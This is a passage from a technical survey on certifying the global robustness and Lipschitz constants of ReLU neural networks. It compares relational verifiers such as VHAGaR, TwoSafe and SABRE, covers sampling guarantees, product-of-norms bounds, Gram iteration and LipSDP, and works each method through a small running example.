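The first neuron of the running network has input x1 − 0.1, which ranges from −1.1 to 0.9 over the whole domain. Its output therefore ranges from 0 to 0.9, and bounding the two copies separately allows their outputs to differ by as much as 0.9. Tracking the difference gives a bound nine times smaller, because Δx is at most 0.1 in either direction and so Δy is too. Doing the same for the other two neurons and adding up the contributions limits the change in the score to 0.3, compared with 2.8 before and a true value of 0.2.

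This last calculation did not use the domain, and dividing 0.3 by ε gives an upper bound of 3 on the Lipschitz constant for the ∞-norm. Lipschitz bounds are thus an indirect way to prove the same kind of property. Methods that work on pairs can give tighter bounds if they also use what is known about the individual runs. For example, if a ReLU is off in both copies, the difference between its two outputs is exactly zero.

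### Interleaving the two copies

Wang, Huang and Zhu (2022) built a certification method around this idea in *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding*. Their encoding, ITNE, links each neuron in one copy to its counterpart in the other. It bounds how much the scores can change, so it addresses the score-based property of Katz and colleagues. A successor, GROCET, moved the certification to graphics processors.

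*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* describes the approximation that ITNE uses at a ReLU. Suppose we know that Δx lies between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. The possible pairs (Δx, Δy) form two triangles that meet at the origin. This shape is not convex, so a linear program, which can be solved quickly, cannot represent it exactly. ITNE encloses it between two straight lines:

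l(u − Δx)/(u − l) ≤ Δy ≤ u(Δx − l)/(u − l).

For the first neuron of the running network, l = −0.1 and u = 0.1, so the lines are

Δx/2 − 0.05 ≤ Δy ≤ Δx/2 + 0.05.

At Δx = 0.1 this gives a range from 0 to 0.1, which is correct. At Δx = 0 the true difference is zero, but the lines allow anything from −0.05 to 0.05. Errors like this can accumulate from layer to layer, so a robust network may fail the test.

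### Mixed-integer programming with dependencies

VHAGaR, the program from *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* that bounds the smallest safe margin, also represents both copies but can solve the problem exactly. Finding that margin directly requires a condition on all inputs, which standard solvers do not accept. VHAGaR therefore looks for the largest margin at which some input can still be pushed into another class. The two problems have the same answer, up to the computer's rounding precision.

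The resulting mixed-integer program has one binary variable for each ReLU in each copy, and its worst-case solving time is exponential in the number of these variables. As the solver runs, each successful attack raises the lower bound on the answer, and each proof that larger margins are safe reduces the upper bound. A user can stop the solver at any time and still have a valid interval, whose upper end is a safe threshold.

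Two additions make this practical. The first is a set of dependencies between the copies. Suppose the perturbation blackens one pixel. A neuron in a convolutional layer sees only a small window of the image, so if its window does not contain that pixel, its output is the same in both copies, and they can share one yes-or-no variable. If the window does contain the pixel and the neuron's weight there is positive, blackening the pixel cannot increase the neuron's output, which gives an inequality between the copies. VHAGaR finds more such relations in deeper layers by solving smaller optimization problems.

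The second is an attack that starts from a set of inputs with a wide range of margins, rather than from a fixed image, and changes the inputs and the perturbations together to find vulnerable inputs with larger margins. The largest margin it finds is immediately a lower bound. The attack also records which ReLUs are on for most of the inputs it finds, and gives this to the solver as a hint about where to search.

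The tests covered image classifiers for handwritten digits, clothing and small colour photographs, with a three-hour limit. The gap between VHAGaR's upper and lower bounds averaged 1.9, compared with 154.7 for Marabou. VHAGaR was 78.6 times faster than the same mixed-integer program without the two additions. On a convolutional digit network with 540 neurons and a perturbation that blackened part of the image, VHAGaR's bounds met after 72 seconds.

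These gaps are in units of margin, so an average of 1.9 is hard to interpret without knowing how large the network's margins usually are. One test measured how confidently a network has to recognise a 2 before blackening a 3-by-3 square in the middle of the image cannot make the network classify it as a 3. VHAGaR found the exact threshold, while Marabou left a gap of 86.6 and the plain mixed-integer program left a gap of 10.1. Blackening a fixed square is a convenient case, though, because most of the image stays the same in both copies. When every pixel can change, no input is guaranteed to be equal in both copies, and fewer variables can be shared.

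### Differential halo zonotopes

Athavale and colleagues returned to the confidence-based properties in 2026 with a program called TwoSafe. It represents sets of inputs and outputs as zonotopes. A zonotope is a centre plus a sum of fixed directions, each multiplied by its own variable between −1 and 1. A linear layer maps one zonotope exactly to another, and each ReLU whose state is uncertain adds one more direction to cover the approximation error.

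Representing all pairs of inputs that are close together, and no others, is difficult. If both copies use the same variables, the zonotope contains only pairs of identical inputs, and a proof would cover no actual perturbations. If their variables are independent, the inputs can be far apart. The second input can also be defined as the first plus a perturbation, but then it can leave the domain. For example, with inputs between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, the second input ranges from −0.1 to 1.1, and the program may report counterexamples that cannot occur.

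TwoSafe divides the perturbation equally between the two inputs. For an input with midpoint c and half-width r, it sets

x = c + (r − ε/2)·a + (ε/2)·b,

y = c + (r − ε/2)·a + (ε/2)·b′,

where a, b and b′ vary independently between −1 and 1. The shared variable a chooses a location, and b and b′ move each input within a small halo around it. In the example with inputs between 0 and 1, this gives x = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05b, with b′ in place of b for y. Both inputs stay in the domain, and their difference is 0.05(b − b′), which is never more than 0.1. Conversely, every permitted pair has a location a within 0.05 of both inputs, so the encoding leaves nothing out.

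TwoSafe then sends three zonotopes through the network together, one for each copy and one for the difference between them. At the output, it uses a linear program for each pair of classes to test whether the first copy could confidently predict one class while the second predicts the other. It replaces the softmax condition with a required margin of at least ln(τ/(1 − τ)). This avoids the error that made the 2024 method weak on networks with many classes.

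If the test is inconclusive, TwoSafe divides the problem into two smaller ones by halving the range of one of the variables a, b or b′. The two resulting sets of inputs overlap slightly, so pairs with one input on each side of the cut are still included. Cutting the domain itself in half would miss pairs such as 0.49 and 0.51, whose inputs would fall in different halves.

The experiments covered four networks and 20 combinations of network, distance and threshold, with a limit of two hours each. TwoSafe decided 12 of the 20 asymmetric properties and 16 of the symmetric ones, proving all but one, for which it found a counterexample. The 2024 method decided only the two combinations for the smallest network, a law-school classifier with four inputs and seven ReLUs. On the others it ran out of time or memory, or returned false counterexamples. Athavale and colleagues say the older method had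 been tested on at most 15 ReLUs, whereas TwoSafe handled a network with 500 ReLUs and 561 inputs and another with six layers of 50 ReLUs.

The number of neurons is a poor guide to how hard a proof will be. For a distance of 0.001 and a threshold of 0.6, TwoSafe proved the asymmetric property for the 500-ReLU activity-recognition network in 1.4 seconds, without dividing the problem. At the same distance and threshold, it timed out on a particle-physics network with only 80 ReLUs. A likely reason is that the larger network was trained with a penalty on the absolute size of its weights, which is known to make verification easier. The activity-recognition network is also shallow compared with the aircraft collision-avoidance network, whose six layers allow more approximation error to accumulate. On the collision-avoidance network, the symmetric property at a threshold of 0.6 took almost two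 hours and 168,798 divisions.

The proofs for the aircraft network are also not fully global, because they cover only a box within its input domain. In that box, one input varies by 0.08 and two others by 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1. The proofs for the activity-recognition network do cover every combination of sensor values.

### Branching on the differences

*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (August 2026) returns to the score-based property and to ITNE's two bounding lines. Its program, SABRE, first runs an existing verifier, RaVeN, which uses those lines along with bounds on the individual copies. If RaVeN cannot prove the property, SABRE picks a neuron and splits the problem into two cases, Δx ≥ 0 and Δx ≤ 0. In each case only one of the two triangles remains, and a linear program can represent it exactly. This removes the false range from −0.05 to 0.05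 at Δx = 0 in our example. SABRE keeps splitting cases until it has proved them all, found a real counterexample or run out of time.

Branch-and-bound methods for local robustness usually split the problem by whether a neuron is on or off. On a small example network, splitting this way left the output difference between −0.15 and 0.15, while splitting by the sign of one difference narrowed the range to between −0.067 and 0.15.

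SABRE chooses a neuron by estimating the benefit of each possible division from the dual of the linear program, an equivalent problem whose objective is a sum with separate terms for each neuron. In the tests, this rule resolved 204 problems that RaVeN alone could not, compared with 116 when neurons were chosen at random. The two variants that divided problems into on and off cases resolved 93 and 98.

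Even so, RaVeN and SABRE together resolved only 319 of 817 problems, or 39%, on networks with 305 to 9,518 neurons, within time limits of seven minutes to two hours. The share resolved ranged from 54% for a fully connected network that classifies digits to 21% for a network that classifies small colour photographs.

On the photograph network, dividing by whether neurons are on or off worked better than SABRE for small perturbations. When pixels could differ by 1/256, it resolved 16 problems and SABRE only 5. At 3/256, it resolved 4 and SABRE 8. The differences between the copies are already tightly bounded when the perturbation is small, so dividing them further gains little.

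SABRE can also fail to prove a property that is true, as its paper acknowledges. For the running network, we found earlier that tracking the differences limits the change in score to 0.3, and no amount of branching on their signs improves this bound. When x1 increases by 0.1, the linear program allows the first neuron's output to rise by 0.1 while the second neuron's output falls by 0.1. Only one of these can actually happen, because both would require x1 to cross the whole strip from −0.1 to 0.1. The sign of the change in x1 does not show which side of the strip x1 is on. Branching on whether the first neuron is on in each copy supplies this information and gives the exact value of 0.2.

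The image problems in these tests are also much closer to local robustness than the name of the property suggests, because the property only compares pairs of inputs inside a small box around one image. For the digits and photographs, pixel values can differ from that image by at most 12/256. Larger domains are harder because more ReLUs can be either on or off. In one set of tests, allowing all input dimensions to vary instead of one in eight increased the average number of undecided ReLUs from 17 to 406, out of 2,068, and the number of problems that SABRE resolved fell from 41 to 24, out of 45.

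The differences in property and domain make it misleading to rank the methods by network size alone.

| Method | Property | Networks | Domain | Time limit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product network, Athavale and colleagues, 2024 | Asymmetric confidence | Up to 15 ReLUs | Whole domain | 2 hours in the 2026 comparison | 2 of 20 decided |
| VHAGaR, *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* | Smallest safe margin | Image classifiers, including one with 540 neurons | All possible images | 3 hours | Average gap of 1.9 between bounds |
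| TwoSafe, Athavale and colleagues, 2026 | Both confidence properties | Up to 500 ReLUs and 561 inputs | Whole domain, except for the aircraft network | 2 hours | 12 of 20 asymmetric and 16 of 20 symmetric decided |
| SABRE, *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* | Bounded score change | 305 to 9,518 neurons | Small boxes around images; operating ranges for the aircraft network | 7 minutes to 2 hours | 319 of 817 resolved |

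### Sampling and probabilistic guarantees

When these methods can't handle a network, we can still get a weaker guarantee that doesn't cover all pairs. We draw inputs at random, check local robustness at each one, and use statistics to bound the share of inputs that fail. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* describes two families of such methods. One samples from the input space, as Levy and co-authors do in their 2023 tool gRoMA, and the other uses a given dataset.

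If a share p of inputs violates the property, then n independent samples miss all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.001 and n = 3,000, this is about 0.05. So if 3,000 samples all pass, we can say with 95% confidence that at most one input in 1,000 violates the property. The number of samples needed doesn't depend on the size of the network or the number of inputs, although each local check takes longer on a larger network.

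This guarantee involves two different probabilities. The 95% refers to the random choice of samples. If we repeated the procedure many times on a network that fails for more than one input in 1,000, the network would pass at most 5% of the time. The one in 1,000 refers to the distribution from which we drew the inputs, so it no longer applies if the inputs in use follow another distribution. Blohm and co-authors name both parts of the guarantee in the title of their 2025 paper, *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*.

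We can calculate how often random sampling misses violations in the running example network. Let the inputs be uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, with ε = 0.1, and suppose someone claims that every input with a score of at least 0.15 keeps its class. The claim is false, but only about 1.1% of inputs violate it. A sample of 100 inputs misses them all with probability 0.33, even if each local check is perfect. If we raise the threshold to 0.199, the claim is still false, but only one input in 5,000 violates it, and a sample of 1,000 misses all the violations about four times out of five.

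Sampling therefore tends to underestimate the safe threshold. In the test with the blackened square, sampling found thresholds about a third of the true one. On average over the experiments, VHAGaR's lower bounds were 9.2 times higher than those found from a dataset and 25.6 times higher than those found from random inputs. Someone who relied on the sampled thresholds would have trusted predictions that a permitted perturbation could still change. An attacker can search for inputs that produce such predictions, including inputs outside the distribution that was sampled.

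## Multiplying layer norms and tightening the product

Searching over pairs of inputs can take hours even for a network with a few hundred neurons. Bounding the Lipschitz constant of each layer separately and multiplying the bounds takes much less computation, and it works for networks with millions of weights. The product is a certified upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant as long as each layer's bound is certified. It is often far too large, but several refinements reduce it with a moderate amount of extra computation.

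### The product bound

Suppose h has Lipschitz constant L_h and g has Lipschitz constant L_g. Then

‖g(h(x)) − g(h(y))‖ ≤ L_g ‖h(x) − h(y)‖ ≤ L_g L_h ‖x − y‖,

so applying g after h gives a function with a constant of at most L_g L_h. Biases and ReLUs never increase a distance, so a ReLU network has the product bound,

L ≤ ‖W_K‖ · … · ‖W_1‖.

For the running example network in the 2-norm, the first layer has norm √2 and the output weights (1, −1, 1) have norm √3. Their product is √6 ≈ 2.449, while the true Lipschitz constant is √2 ≈ 1.414. Using the product instead of the true constant reduces the certified radius at (1, 1) from 1.343 to 0.776.

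Real networks also contain other kinds of layers. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* introduced AutoLip, an algorithm that extends the product to any network whose operations have bounded slopes. It goes through the operations in the order the network runs them. For each operation, it multiplies each input's bound by the operation's largest slope with respect to that input, then adds the results. This gives the product in a plain chain of layers and a sum where branches meet.

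| Layer | Factor in the 2-norm | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | Spectral norm of the weight matrix | None |
| Convolution | Spectral norm of the matrix that the kernel stands for | Depends on the padding |
| ReLU, tanh, softplus | 1 | None |
| Sigmoid | 1/4 | None |
| GELU | About 1.13 | Round up |
| Max-pooling | 1 | Windows do not overlap |
| Average pooling over N entries | 1/√N | Windows do not overlap |
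| Batch normalization | Largest absolute scale of any channel | Statistics are fixed |
| Residual block x + φ(x) | 1 + the bound for φ | None |
| Two branches side by side | √(a² + b²) | a and b bound the branches |
| Dot-product attention | No finite factor | Finite only on bounded inputs |

Luo and colleagues corrected some of the activation constants. Earlier work had used 1 for the sigmoid, which gives a valid bound but makes it four times too large at every sigmoid layer. Using 1 for GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, would not guarantee a valid bound, because GELU's constant is about 1.13. Over twelve layers, the product would be too small by a factor of 1.13 to the power 12, or about 4.3.

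A similar mistake is possible with max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each window. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* gives the Lipschitz constant of max-pooling as 1, but in the 2-norm this is true only when the windows do not overlap. With windows of 3 by 3 pixels placed two pixels apart, as in AlexNet, one pixel can be the largest in four windows. Raising that pixel by 1 raises four outputs by 1, a change of 2 in the 2-norm, so the constant is 2.

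Batch normalization rescales each channel using statistics from the current batch during training and fixed statistics after deployment. With fixed statistics, it is a linear layer plus a constant, and merging it into the preceding weight matrix gives a tighter bound. For example, if the weight matrix is diagonal with entries 10 and 1 and the normalization multiplies the channels by 0.1 and 1, the product of the separate norms is 10, but the merged matrix has norm 1. Layer normalization cannot be merged this way because it divides by the standard deviation of the current input. Its slope can reach 1/√c, where c is the small constant that prevents division by zero. If c = 0.00001, this maximum is about 316, before any learned scaling.

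A residual block adds its input to the output of a branch φ. Its Lipschitz bound, 1 + Lip(φ), allows for the worst case, in which a change in the input always changes the branch's output in the same direction. Twenty blocks whose branches have constant 1 get a bound of 2 to the power 20, or about a million. For general networks with skip connections, Luo and colleagues derive a bound that multiplies the factors along each path from input to output and adds up the products. AutoLip's procedure gives the same sum, although they present theirs as new. They also recommend splitting the network at points that every path passes through. This shortens the calculation, but if each part is bounded by its own path sum, the bound stays the same, although they describe it as much tighter. For two residual blocks whose branches have constants a and b, (1 + a)(1 + b) = 1 + a + b + ab, with one term for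 each of the four paths.

The product rule gives no finite bound when one factor has no finite Lipschitz constant. Standard dot-product attention, the central operation of transformers, has none because its slope grows with the size of the input. *LipsAM* (Matsumoto, Uchida and colleagues, 2026) describes another example from audio processing, where networks often change the magnitude of a complex number z and keep its phase z/|z|. Adding 1 to the magnitude, for instance, makes the output jump from near −1 to near 1 as z increases through zero along the real line. Matsumoto and colleagues prove that such a network is Lipschitz exactly when the magnitude rule is Lipschitz and no output magnitude exceeds a fixed multiple of the corresponding input magnitude.

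### Power iteration approaches the norm from below

The usual way to compute a spectral norm is power iteration:

1. Choose a random vector v of length 1.
2. Compute WᵀWv.
3. Divide the result by its length and call it v.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 as often as desired, then return ‖Wv‖.

Step 2 multiplies the part of v along each singular direction of W by the square of the corresponding singular value. The part with the largest singular value grows fastest, so v turns towards the direction that W stretches most.

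For the first layer of the running network, multiplying a vector by W1ᵀW1 doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged. If v starts at (0.6, 0.8), ‖W1v‖ is 1.166, and after one, two and three repetitions it is 1.301, 1.378 and 1.405. These values stay below the true norm of 1.414 because the spectral norm is the maximum of ‖Wv‖ over all vectors of length 1, and the algorithm evaluates only one of them. How fast the values rise depends on the gap between the two largest singular values. If v started at (0, 1), it would stay there and the estimate would remain 1.

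Small errors also multiply across layers. If power iteration returns 99% of the true norm in each of 20 layers, the product is only 82% of the true product, and the certified radii are 22% too large. An attacker can exploit such an underestimate. More iterations shrink the error but do not guarantee an upper bound.

### Gram iteration approaches it from above

*Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (2023) introduced a method whose every intermediate value is an upper bound. Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen (2024), in *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings*, extended it to other matrix norms and to the padding that most image networks use. It replaces W by WᵀW, then does the same to the result, and so on. Each replacement squares all the singular values. After t − 1 replacements, the method takes the Frobenius norm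 (the square root of the sum of squared entries) and undoes the squaring with a root. In terms of the singular values σ_1, σ_2, … of W, the result is

(σ_1^(2^t) + σ_2^(2^t) + …)^(1/2^t).

The sum includes the largest singular value and has no negative terms, so the result is never below the spectral norm. As t grows, the largest term dominates and the result approaches the spectral norm. For W1, whose singular values are √2 and 1, the Frobenius norm is √3 ≈ 1.732, and three successive replacements reduce this to 1.495, 1.425 and 1.415. Three rounds of power iteration give a lower bound of 1.404, so the spectral norm lies between 1.404 and 1.415.

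Repeated squaring soon produces numbers too large for the computer to represent. The algorithm therefore divides the matrix by its Frobenius norm before each replacement and records the factor, which it must restore at the end to keep the bound valid.

Delattre and colleagues state that the method converges quadratically for every matrix, meaning roughly that the error is squared at each step. This is true when one singular value is larger than all the others, but their proof contains an algebra error and the general claim is false. For the 2-by-2 identity matrix, the successive bounds are 1.414, 1.189, 1.091 and 1.044, so the error only roughly halves at each step. This case matters in practice because some robust networks use orthogonal layers, whose singular values are all equal. For an orthogonal matrix of size 64, the bound is 3.3% too high after six steps and 0.2% too high after ten.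 The bound is valid after every step, so stopping early only makes it looser.

### Norms of convolutions

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, its kernel, over the image. This is a linear map, but its matrix is far larger than the kernel. With 64 channels in and out and 32 by 32 pixel images, a 3 by 3 kernel has 36,864 weights, while the matrix has more than 4 billion entries. Power iteration can avoid building this matrix. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* uses the fact that WᵀWx is the gradient of ½‖f(x) − f(0)‖² for a layer f, so the software that trains the network can compute step 2 directly, though the result is still a lower bound.

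*The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* (2018) computes the norm of a convolutional layer with Fourier transforms. The method is exact if the image wraps round, so that the left neighbour of a pixel on the left edge is the pixel at the right end of the same row. Following the steps in *Fantastic Four* (2019), we pad the kernel with zeros to the size of the image and take the Fourier transform for each pair of input and output channels. This gives a small matrix for each frequency, with one entry per channel pair. The singular values of the layer are those of all these matrices together, so the layer's norm is the largest of their norms. In the example above, one matrix with 65,536 rows becomes 1,024 matrices with 64 rows each.

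*Asymptotic Singular Value Distribution of Linear Convolutional Layers* (2020) points out, however, that most networks surround the image with zeros instead of wrapping it round. The Fourier value is then an approximation that can be too small. For example, the kernel (−1, 1, −1) subtracts from each pixel its two neighbours. On a row of three pixels, its norm is 2 with wrapping but 1 + √2 ≈ 2.414 with zeros at the ends. The difference is tiny for large images, but a certified bound must not be too small.

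Delattre and colleagues give two remedies. One keeps the Fourier method, applies Gram iteration to the small matrices, and multiplies the result by

(1/(1 − α))^(1/2^t), with α = 2^t · ⌊k/2⌋ / n,

for a kernel of width k and an image of width n, where ⌊k/2⌋ is k/2 rounded down. For k = 3, n = 224 and t = 5, this adds 0.5%. The lemma behind their proof appears to call for an α twice as large, which would add 1.1%, a small price for caution. The formula also requires α to be below 1, which limits the number of iterations on small images. Their own test used images of width 32 and six iterations, which the condition does not allow.

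The other remedy needs no Fourier transform. Applying WᵀW is a convolution with a larger kernel, apart from border effects that can only reduce the norm, so Gram iteration can work on the kernel alone. At the end it adds up the absolute weights for each channel, takes the largest sum and undoes the squaring. For (−1, 1, −1), one step gives the kernel (1, −2, 3, −2, 1). Its absolute weights add up to 9, so the bound is √9 = 3 for images of any width. On random kernels with up to 32 channels, where Delattre and colleagues could compute the true norm for comparison, this version was the most accurate method they tried. Power iteration's estimate was visibly too low even after 100 iterations.

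A stride greater than 1 makes the layer skip some output positions. This cannot increase the norm, so the bound for stride 1 still holds.

### Why the product is too large

The product can be inexact even when every layer norm is exact, partly because successive layers usually stretch different directions most. W1 stretches the input direction (1, 0) most and maps it to the direction (1, −1, 0), but the output layer stretches (1, −1, 1) most. Without its ReLUs, the running network would be the linear map with weights (2, 1), whose norm is √5 ≈ 2.236. The product √6 would equal the norm of this map only if the two directions matched.

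The ReLUs account for the rest of the excess. In the running example, the first two neurons are never both active, which reduces the constant from √5 to √2. Multiplying norms does not capture this reduction, because it discards all information about individual neurons.

In deep networks, misalignment can loosen the product bound by a large factor at every layer. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* analyses an idealised case in which each layer strongly stretches only one direction and these directions are random. Let u be the direction that leaves one layer and v the direction that the next layer stretches. The ReLUs between them can keep or drop each term of the sum u_1v_1 + u_2v_2 + …, so the sum is largest in size when they keep only the positive terms or only the negative ones. For random directions in a wide layer, either sum has size close to 1/π. The product bound is then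 too large by a factor of about π for every layer of ReLUs, or nearly 100 in total for five weight matrices. Trained layers are neither random nor dominated by one direction, so the paper treats this as the best improvement one can hope for.

### Optimizing over the gates

One refinement keeps the weight matrices together and treats each ReLU as a gate that is open or closed. Wherever the network is smooth, its Jacobian is W_K Λ_(K−1) … Λ_1 W_1, where each Λ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every neuron that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off. If we let the gates take any combination of values, whether or not an input produces it, then

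L ≤ the maximum of ‖W_K Λ_(K−1) … Λ_1 W_1‖ over all gates.

For the running network with gates λ1, λ2 and λ3, the gradient is (λ1 + λ2, λ3). Its norm is largest when all three gates are open, which gives a free-gates bound of √5, although no input opens all three at once.

The number of combinations doubles with each neuron, so a full search is feasible only for tiny networks. SeqLip, also from *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, divides the problem by layers. It factors each weight matrix as UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain the singular directions and Σ the singular values. It then splits every inner Σ into two square roots, one for each neighbouring ReLU layer, and leaves the first and last Σ whole. For each ReLU layer, it finds the gates that maximise the norm of the part between the two sets of singular directions, then multiplies these maxima. The running network has only one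 ReLU layer, so no Σ has to be split and SeqLip also gives √5.

For layers of up to about 20 neurons, the program can find the maxima by trying all gate combinations, roughly a million per layer, and the result is a certified upper bound. For larger layers, the paper uses a gradient search called Greedy SeqLip. This search may miss the best gates, so its result can lie below the true SeqLip bound and is not certified. The authors could check the error only on small layers, where it was at most 1%. For very large layers, they also kept only the 200 largest singular values, which can lower the result further.

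Greedy SeqLip is an estimate, although the paper lists it among its upper bounds. For AlexNet, it gave 5.45 million, compared with 36.2 million for AutoLip. AutoLip's figure is not fully certified either if the layer norms come from power iteration, which the paper proposes for convolutions.

### Averaging over groupings of layers

Combettes and Pesquet (2019), in *Lipschitz Certificates for Layered Network Structures Driven by Averaged Activation Operators*, found an improvement that is always a proof if the norms in it are exact or too large. They start from the identity

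ReLU(z) = ½z + ½|z|.

Half of every ReLU layer is therefore linear, and the other half, the absolute value, never increases a distance. In a network with one hidden layer, the linear half connects the two weight matrices directly and contributes at most ½‖W2W1‖ to the Lipschitz constant. The other half separates them and contributes at most ½‖W2‖‖W1‖. For the running network, the sum is

½(√5 + √6) ≈ 2.343.

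With three weight matrices, there are two ReLU layers to divide in this way, and the bound is the average of four products:

¼(‖W3W2W1‖ + ‖W3W2‖‖W1‖ + ‖W3‖‖W2W1‖ + ‖W3‖‖W2‖‖W1‖).

The number of groupings doubles with each added layer, but many share the same factors. Combettes and Pesquet give a recursion that needs only the norms of products of consecutive matrices, so ten layers require 55 norms even though there are 512 groupings.

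The average is provably never larger than the plain product and never smaller than the free-gates bound. On 1,000 random networks with layers of 8, 10, 6 and 3 units, it averaged 67% of the product, while the free-gates bound averaged 45%. The improvement is limited because the plain product is one of the terms averaged, so with K weight matrices the average cannot be smaller than the product divided by 2^(K−1).

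Neither bound can be smaller than the norm of the network without its ReLUs. For the running network this norm is √5, so neither bound can get closer than that to √2. If all weights are nonnegative, the free-gates bound equals this norm and is exact on the whole input space, because large positive inputs turn on every neuron that depends on the input.

Averaging tightens the bound because half of each ReLU is linear. Max-pooling has no such linear part in general, so Combettes and Pesquet's formula gives only the ordinary product of norms across a max-pooling layer.

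### Rescaling neurons

The product also depends on an arbitrary choice of how to scale each neuron's weights. For any c > 0, ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z), so if we multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by c and divide its outgoing weights by c, the network computes the same function but its layer norms change. Rescaling the first neuron of the running network with c = 100 raises the product from 2.449 to about 141.

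Rescaling can also improve the bound. Suppose we multiply the incoming weights of the first two neurons by 1/√2 and their outgoing weights by √2. The first layer then has norm 1 and the output weights (√2, −√2, 1) have norm √5, so the product is √5. No rescaling can do better, because the product is always at least ‖W2W1‖ = √5, which rescaling doesn't change.

The average of Combettes and Pesquet also falls to √5 after this change. The free-gates bound stays the same under any rescaling, because the factors c and 1/c cancel whether the gate between them is open or closed. Anyone comparing networks by their layer products should rescale them first, because the comparison may otherwise reflect only how the weights happen to be distributed between layers.

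### From the 2-norm to the maximum norm

A Lipschitz bound L for the 2-norm gives a bound of √n · L for the ∞-norm, since a change of at most ε in each of n inputs has a 2-norm of at most √n · ε. For the running network this gives √2 · √6 ≈ 3.464, while the true constant is 2.

The factor √n is 28 for a digit image with 784 pixels and about 55 for a small colour photograph with 3,072 values. It is accurate only when the network is equally sensitive to every input. If a score depends on a single pixel with slope 1, its Lipschitz constant is 1 in both norms. The conversion gives 28 for the digit image, so the certified radius is 28 times too small.

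We can also multiply ∞-norms from the start, using the largest absolute row sum of each weight matrix. For the running network, the factors are 1 and 3, so the bound is 3. In deeper networks, the product of row sums can grow much faster than the product of spectral norms, because taking absolute values prevents positive and negative weights from cancelling. A 100 × 100 matrix with random entries of 1 and −1 has row sums of 100 but a spectral norm of only about 20. Two such layers give a bound of 10,000 with row sums and about 4,000 with spectral norms, including the factor of 10 for converting to the ∞-norm.

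As a third option, Combettes and Pesquet replace every weight by its absolute value, multiply the matrices together, and take the norm of the product. For the ∞-norm, this only requires multiplying a vector of ones by each absolute weight matrix in turn and taking the largest entry of the result. This bound is never larger than the product of the row sums, and rescaling neurons does not change it. For the running network it is again 3. All three calculations take little compute and give valid upper bounds, so a user can run them all and keep the smallest.

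## Tighter bounds by semidefinite programming

The product bound uses only the fact that a ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs. A ReLU's output also never falls when its input rises, which rules out many of the worst cases that the product bound allows for. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains the difference with two neurons whose outputs are subtracted, such as φ(2x) − φ(x). The slope of this expression can reach 3 if the activation φ can have any slope between −1 and 1, but only 2 if φ's slopes must lie between 0 and 1.

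Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues used this fact in a method called LipSDP, which they introduced in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019). LipSDP computes an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant in the 2-norm by solving a semidefinite program (SDP), a convex optimization problem whose constraints require matrices to have no negative eigenvalues.

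### One inequality per neuron

Run the network on two inputs and follow one neuron through both runs. Let Δz be the difference between the neuron's two inputs and Δy the difference between its two outputs. The activation is slope-restricted on [α, β] if

α ≤ Δy/Δz ≤ β whenever Δz ≠ 0.

ReLU and tanh have slopes between 0 and 1, and the sigmoid has slopes between 0 and 1/4. We can write the same condition without a fraction:

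(Δy − αΔz)(βΔz − Δy) ≥ 0.

For a ReLU this becomes Δy(Δz − Δy) ≥ 0. The neuron's bias has cancelled out.

### Combining the inequalities

Suppose the network has one hidden layer of ReLUs, with weights W1 before it and W2 after it. If the input changes by Δx, the neurons' inputs change by Δz = W1Δx and the network's output changes by W2Δy. We want the smallest ρ for which we can prove

‖W2Δy‖² ≤ ρ‖Δx‖²

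for every pair of inputs, because then L ≤ √ρ.

The proof uses the S-procedure, a standard way of deriving one quadratic inequality from others. Give each neuron i a multiplier λ_i ≥ 0 and look for values that satisfy

ρ‖Δx‖² − ‖W2Δy‖² − 2 Σ λ_i Δy_i(Δz_i − Δy_i) ≥ 0

for all vectors Δx and Δy, including combinations that no two runs of the network could produce. When the differences do come from two runs, every term in the sum is at least zero. Leaving out the sum can therefore only increase the left side, and what remains is the inequality we wanted.

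The left side is a quadratic form in Δx and Δy, so it is never negative exactly when its matrix has no negative eigenvalues. With the multipliers on the diagonal of a matrix T, the condition is

[[ρI, −W1ᵀT], [−TW1, 2T − W2ᵀW2]] ⪰ 0,

where ⪰ 0 means "has no negative eigenvalues". The matrix is linear in ρ and in the multipliers, so finding the smallest ρ is an SDP, and a solver can approach its global minimum in polynomial time.

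### The running network by hand

The running network is small enough to solve without a computer. Let the input change by (u, v) and the outputs of the three neurons by a, b and c. The three ReLU inequalities are

a(u − a) ≥ 0, b(−u − b) ≥ 0 and c(v − c) ≥ 0,

and the score changes by a − b + c. With ρ = 5 and multipliers of 2.5, 2.5 and 5, the left side of the S-procedure is a sum of squares:

5(u² + v²) − (a − b + c)² − 5a(u − a) − 5b(−u − b) − 10c(v − c)

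= 5(u − (a − b)/2)² + 5(v − c)² + 2.5(a + b)² + 0.25(a − b − 4c)².

Expanding both sides confirms the identity. A sum of squares is never negative, so L ≤ √5 ≈ 2.236.

No other multipliers give a smaller ρ. Take u = 2, v = 1, a = 2, b = −2 and c = 1, so that each neuron's output changes by as much as its input. All three inequality terms are then zero, whatever their multipliers. The score changes by 5 and the input by √5, so ρ must be at least 25/5 = 5.

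These changes would require the first two neurons to be on together, which the biases of −0.1 prevent, but the biases do not appear in the SDP. If they were +1, both neurons would be on for x1 between −1 and 1, and the Lipschitz constant would be √5. Any method that uses only the weights must give a bound that holds for both networks, so its bound here cannot be below √5. At (1, 1) the certified radius is 1.9/√5 ≈ 0.850, compared with 0.776 from the plain product and 1.343 from the true constant.

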